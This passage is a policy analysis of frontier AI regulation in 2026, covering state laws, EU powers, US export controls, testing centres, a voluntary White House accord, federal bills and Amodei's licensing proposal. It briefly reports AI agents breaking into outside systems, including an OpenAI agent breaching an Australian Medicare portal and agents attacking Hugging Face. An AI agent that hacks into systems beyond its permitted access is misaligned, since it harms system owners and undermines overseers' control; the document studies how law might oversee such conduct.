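Illinois's SB 315 goes further on verification by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. An audit can establish whether a company followed its own rules, but following them doesn't mean they were strict enough.

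California added two laws in 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models and given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405, as introduced, would have set up a public register of AI auditors with rules on their conduct. Neither bill, as introduced, would have let anyone stop a release.

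New York came closest among the states to banning the release of dangerous models. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments replaced this ban with duties modelled on California's.

### A break-in that may not count as an incident

An internal OpenAI agent breached the Australian Medicare portal and nobody was hurt, which makes the breach a useful case for reading these laws. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers death or bodily injury after someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Breaking into a server that holds aggregated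 statistics probably fits none of these categories.

If the law had counted the breach as a reportable incident, OpenAI would have had to file an official report before it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, so a 72-hour limit would have expired by 15 August and a 15-day limit by 27 August.

Even then, the report would have gone to a state office in Sacramento or Albany. SB 53 does not require anyone to tell the server's owner, the only person who can fix the vulnerability. Lawmakers could solve both problems by widening the definition, for example to cover any unauthorised access to an outside system, and by setting a separate deadline for telling the victim.

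### Who holds which power

| Authority | Can it demand a document? | Can it demand a test? | Can it stop a release? | Use in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Commission | Yes | Yes, and it can appoint experts to do it | Yes, by having a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Powers date only from August |
| California, New York and Illinois | Yes | Only Illinois, through audits from 2028 | No | California's documents, since January. New York's duties start in 2027 |
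| US Commerce Department | In export licensing | No general power over AI models | It can require a licence for access by foreigners | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June |
| CAISSI, the US testing centre | No | Only if the developer agrees | No | Tests by agreement |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | Only if the developer agrees | No | Tests by agreement, including those of Astra |

Articles 91 to 93 of the Act let the Commission request documents, evaluate a model through an interface or its source code, and call on the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses. No other authority discussed here has all three powers under a law written for AI. These powers do not amount to a licensing system, because a developer that has submitted its model report can sell the model without waiting for an answer. The Commission can act after release, which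 works for a hosted agent but not for published weights.

Governments held up two releases in the summer of 2026. Both delays came from the US federal government, which had no law on the safety of frontier models, rather than from the Commission.

### An export rule and a request

The Commerce Department ordered the June restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under the Export Administration Regulations (Dasgupta, 2026, *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive*). Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The Associated Press described it as the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI (*Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

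Export law governs who receives a technology, but it contains no test of whether an agent is safe for an American to use. The order also applied within companies, and Anthropic's own foreign employees lost access, according to *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026).

Customers faced the same problem. Mondaq warns that the controls can extend to autonomous agents and internal tools that send prompts or code to a restricted model. If an American bank runs a coding agent on such a model, and the agent sends it requests from an engineer with a foreign passport, the bank may be exporting without a licence, even if nobody at the bank has logged in to Anthropic's website. A company that deploys agents therefore needs a list of the models each agent can call, including fallback models.

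The evidence supports June reports that Washington asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6, whose flagship version is Sol, though no formal order has come to light. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI delayed a full public launch at the government's request and gave the model to a small group of vetted partners. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, complained publicly that same week, writing that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

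The government restricted the release, though it seems to have done so without using a legal power to stop it. OpenAI could in theory have refused, but it had just watched the Commerce Department take a rival's two best models offline and may not have treated the request as optional. The practice also began before June. Commerce was already deciding in May who could use Anthropic's Mythos, and was fighting the intelligence agencies over who should be in charge, according to *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* by the newsletter writer Zvi (thezvi).

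A request is harder for an outsider to judge than an order. A court can examine an order's legal basis, but nobody has to publish the grounds for a request, and the company that agreed to it has little reason to sue.

### The testing centre at the edge of the decision

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was the obvious body to advise on both models, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that it was only peripherally involved. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the model went offline. Transformer reports that the test results had little effect on the outcome, which it attributes to a struggle for influence among people close to the president.

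CAISI has well-regarded technical staff but no legal authority. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, which makes it difficult for anyone else to check Anthropic's account of CAISI's favourable review of Fable 5.

The UK's AISI shows that a testing body can matter without the power to block a release. Like CAISI, it has no direct regulatory powers, but it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Transformer points out that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. A developer that learns of a flaw before launch can fix it even if the tester can't block the launch, but this depends on the developer wanting to know about flaws.

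CAISI is now CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the Center as the industry's main contact in the government for testing and joint research. This role is a service to companies, and the description gives the Center no authority over them.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) reproduces its four commitments. Each company will:

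1. Monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. Empower an internal team to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
3. Work with an independent external auditor or evaluator on the same question.
4. Have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and see that the company acts on them.

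RedState lists eight business signatories, including Amazon's Jeff Bezos and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, while other reports name only six companies and leave out those two. The discrepancy matters because the document's force depends entirely on who has promised what.

The first commitment covers training as well as deployment, so it would apply to agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. The board committee is also useful because it brings in people who do not run the product. But the company picks its own auditor, and none of the four commitments requires it to publish the auditor's findings or to hold back a model while a fault remains unresolved. RedState, which is friendly to the administration, noted that the accord sets no standards. An auditor can therefore confirm that controls are "operating as intended" even if the company designed them to do very little.

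### The bills before Congress

The most developed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July 2026. Zvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, describes its core as a federal version of the Californian and New York laws. For internal use it has three duties, according to Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*:

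- The developer's public framework must explain how it reviews risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model internally.
- The developer must regularly send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use.
- It must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and disclose whether internal use was involved.

The bill would also create an emergency shutdown authority, which belongs to the third kind of power. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would enforce the law, and CAISI would have no role in enforcement. Zvi's main worry is that the bill permanently bars states from enforcing their own rules in this area, so nobody else could step in if the Under Secretary took no interest in enforcement. He also notes that the bill does not require developers to bring catastrophic risk below any particular level. This was his first reading,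 and he had not analysed the full text.

A second bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act of June 2026, would require reports about models that a company uses only internally, including any model that has shown, without prompting, that it can materially speed up AI research. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

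None of these was law in December. Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans, but the Democrats take over both chambers in January. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts 56 Democratic seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. If every Democrat backed a bill, it would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to override a presidential veto.

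Trump opposes binding rules and could veto them. Wiblin expects narrower measures to have the best chance, above all better protection of model weights against Chinese theft. He is less sure about whistleblower protection, incident reports and "kill switches", though he sees signs of very large majorities for them, and he does not list a release licence among these measures.

### Amodei's case for a power to block

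The best-known proposal for such a licence is *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) by Amodei, who heads a company that would need one. He argued that transparency laws had been right while the risks were vague, because rules written too early might have demanded pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He thought this reason no longer applied once models like Mythos had shown what they could do to computer security. He now wanted something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft.

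Under his plan, a qualified third party would test any model above a computing-power threshold in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable, but only in those four areas and with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The testers could be officials or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects.

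His essay of 30 November widened this in several ways. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the five principles:

| Principle | What the law would require of frontier companies |
| --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and reports of serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by agencies or licensed third parties, with power to block a release, a training run or internal use |
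| Embedded evaluators | Access close to an employee's for outside reviewers |
| Speed limit | 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successors, except for safety work |
| Pacing | No training or deployment beyond set capability thresholds without matching progress in safety |

CAISSI, or another qualified agency, would set the thresholds in the last row. Johnson reports that Amodei preferred this to a cap on computing power because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. Amodei did not propose values for the thresholds, which leaves the hardest part to an agency that has never had to make a ruling. The dispute over whether Anthropic had doubled its pace of research shows how much the wording of a single threshold can matter.

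The list of test areas also changed: according to Diario TI's summary, national security replaced automated research, which now has its own rule. National security is a much looser category than the other three. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 on national security grounds, and a law that used the term without defining it would let a regulator do the same again, this time with clear authority.

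The aviation comparison is weaker for agents because an aircraft inspector certifies a design that stays fixed, while a customer can give a certified model new tools and wider permissions. *HarnessRisk* found that changing the harness alone could make the same model several times easier to attack. Regulators could sensibly use a federal test to decide whether a model is too dangerous to sell at all, but the test could not certify the agent that a business later builds with it.

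### Liability and leaving companies to manage themselves

The opposite view is that developers should release models, learn from the faults and pay for the harm. Frazier (2025), in *Following Trump Executive Order on AI, Congress Must Act*, argues that labs discover how to fix AI's flaws by deploying it, so laws that make them hold back may leave the technology less safe. He wants Congress to stop states from enforcing frontier AI laws based on the smallest possibility of disaster, and to encourage information sharing instead.

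Voluntary correction works well for faults that are small and visible. Railway, for example, fixed its interface after the PocketOS deletion without waiting for a regulator. Liability gives companies another reason to take care, and a court can judge what was reasonable after seeing what happened, without having to predict it.

Liability works badly for very large harms because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a release has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $2 trillion of damage, and the developer could pay at most $100 billion. The expected loss to the public is $2 billion, but the developer's expected bill is only $100 million. A $500 million safeguard that removed the risk would be well worth buying, but a developer considering only its legal exposure would not buy it. A victim must also know whom to sue, and Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI told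 it.

In passages quoted by Zvi, Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation should not shield a company from liability, which conflicts with the defence for certified models in the first version of SB 813. He also argues that federal law should set minimum requirements that states may exceed, which conflicts with the permanent preemption in the FRONTIER Act. Zvi agrees with him on both points.

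### Who controls the regulator

Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Freedom Bunker reports the objections of one critic, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company. He argues that if only companies with large legal teams can meet the rules, incumbents will write them and shut out newcomers. He also objects that Amodei writes for pages about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who would control the kill switch.

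Amodei answers the first objection by saying that the law would apply only to frontier companies. This protects a start-up that builds on someone else's model, but a company trying to become the sixth or seventh frontier developer would still bear the full cost of compliance just as it started to compete. Anthropic has also promised substantial money to promote its legislative proposals, so it is reasonable to suspect that it wants rules that suit itself. That doesn't make the rules bad. A better test is whether a given clause would bind Anthropic when it would rather not be bound, as a 60-day wait would have done between its September and November releases.

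The second point is stronger. Amodei called for protections against favouritism in June but didn't describe any. The worry is concrete because, over the summer, the government chose which organisations could use Mythos 5 and published no rule for the choice. A law that lets an agency block releases could require it to publish its criterion before it tests a model, give written reasons for its decision within a few days, and defend them before a judge who can read the secret evidence. Similar conditions make a developer's decision checkable, and there is no obvious reason to hold the agency to a lower standard.

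A regulator can also fail by being too small. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework that requires CAISI to evaluate each model before release but does not let it block the release. If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway. If five developers each submit a model in the same month and CAISI has the staff to finish two evaluations, the other three models can legally be released without a CAISI evaluation. The Institute also questions the plan to build a private assessment industry from nothing. It argues that a government team could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier labs to cover.

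### One document for the law, another for use

Zvi doubts that mandatory risk reports will achieve much with a company that treats them as a formality. He does not see how to specify a report that would be hard for xAI or Meta to game. He has the same doubt about Anthropic, which already has a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its main policy. He fears that a company will make one submission for the law and another "for real".

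SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, and the attorney general can fine it for breaking any promise in that document. This gives companies a reason to promise less in the framework and keep their stricter rules in a separate policy that they are free to change.

Lawmakers could weaken that incentive by setting minimum contents for the framework, as the EU's Code does to some extent for its signatories. They could also demand the dated, unedited papers that executives had in front of them when they approved a release, instead of a report written for the regulator. A company might respond by writing less down, but someone would still have to brief the people who decide, and an auditor with access to staff could check the file against what those people remember.

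Other critics think all of this is too little. Lifland believes that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. That is far longer than the American lead over China allows, so he thinks it would require an international agreement. He would pause AI research first and negotiate from there. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Fist and colleagues are unsure that even pacing would do more good than harm. They would start with duties that impose little burden if the danger proves exaggerated, such as incident reports, whistleblower protection and disclosure of how companies manage automated research.
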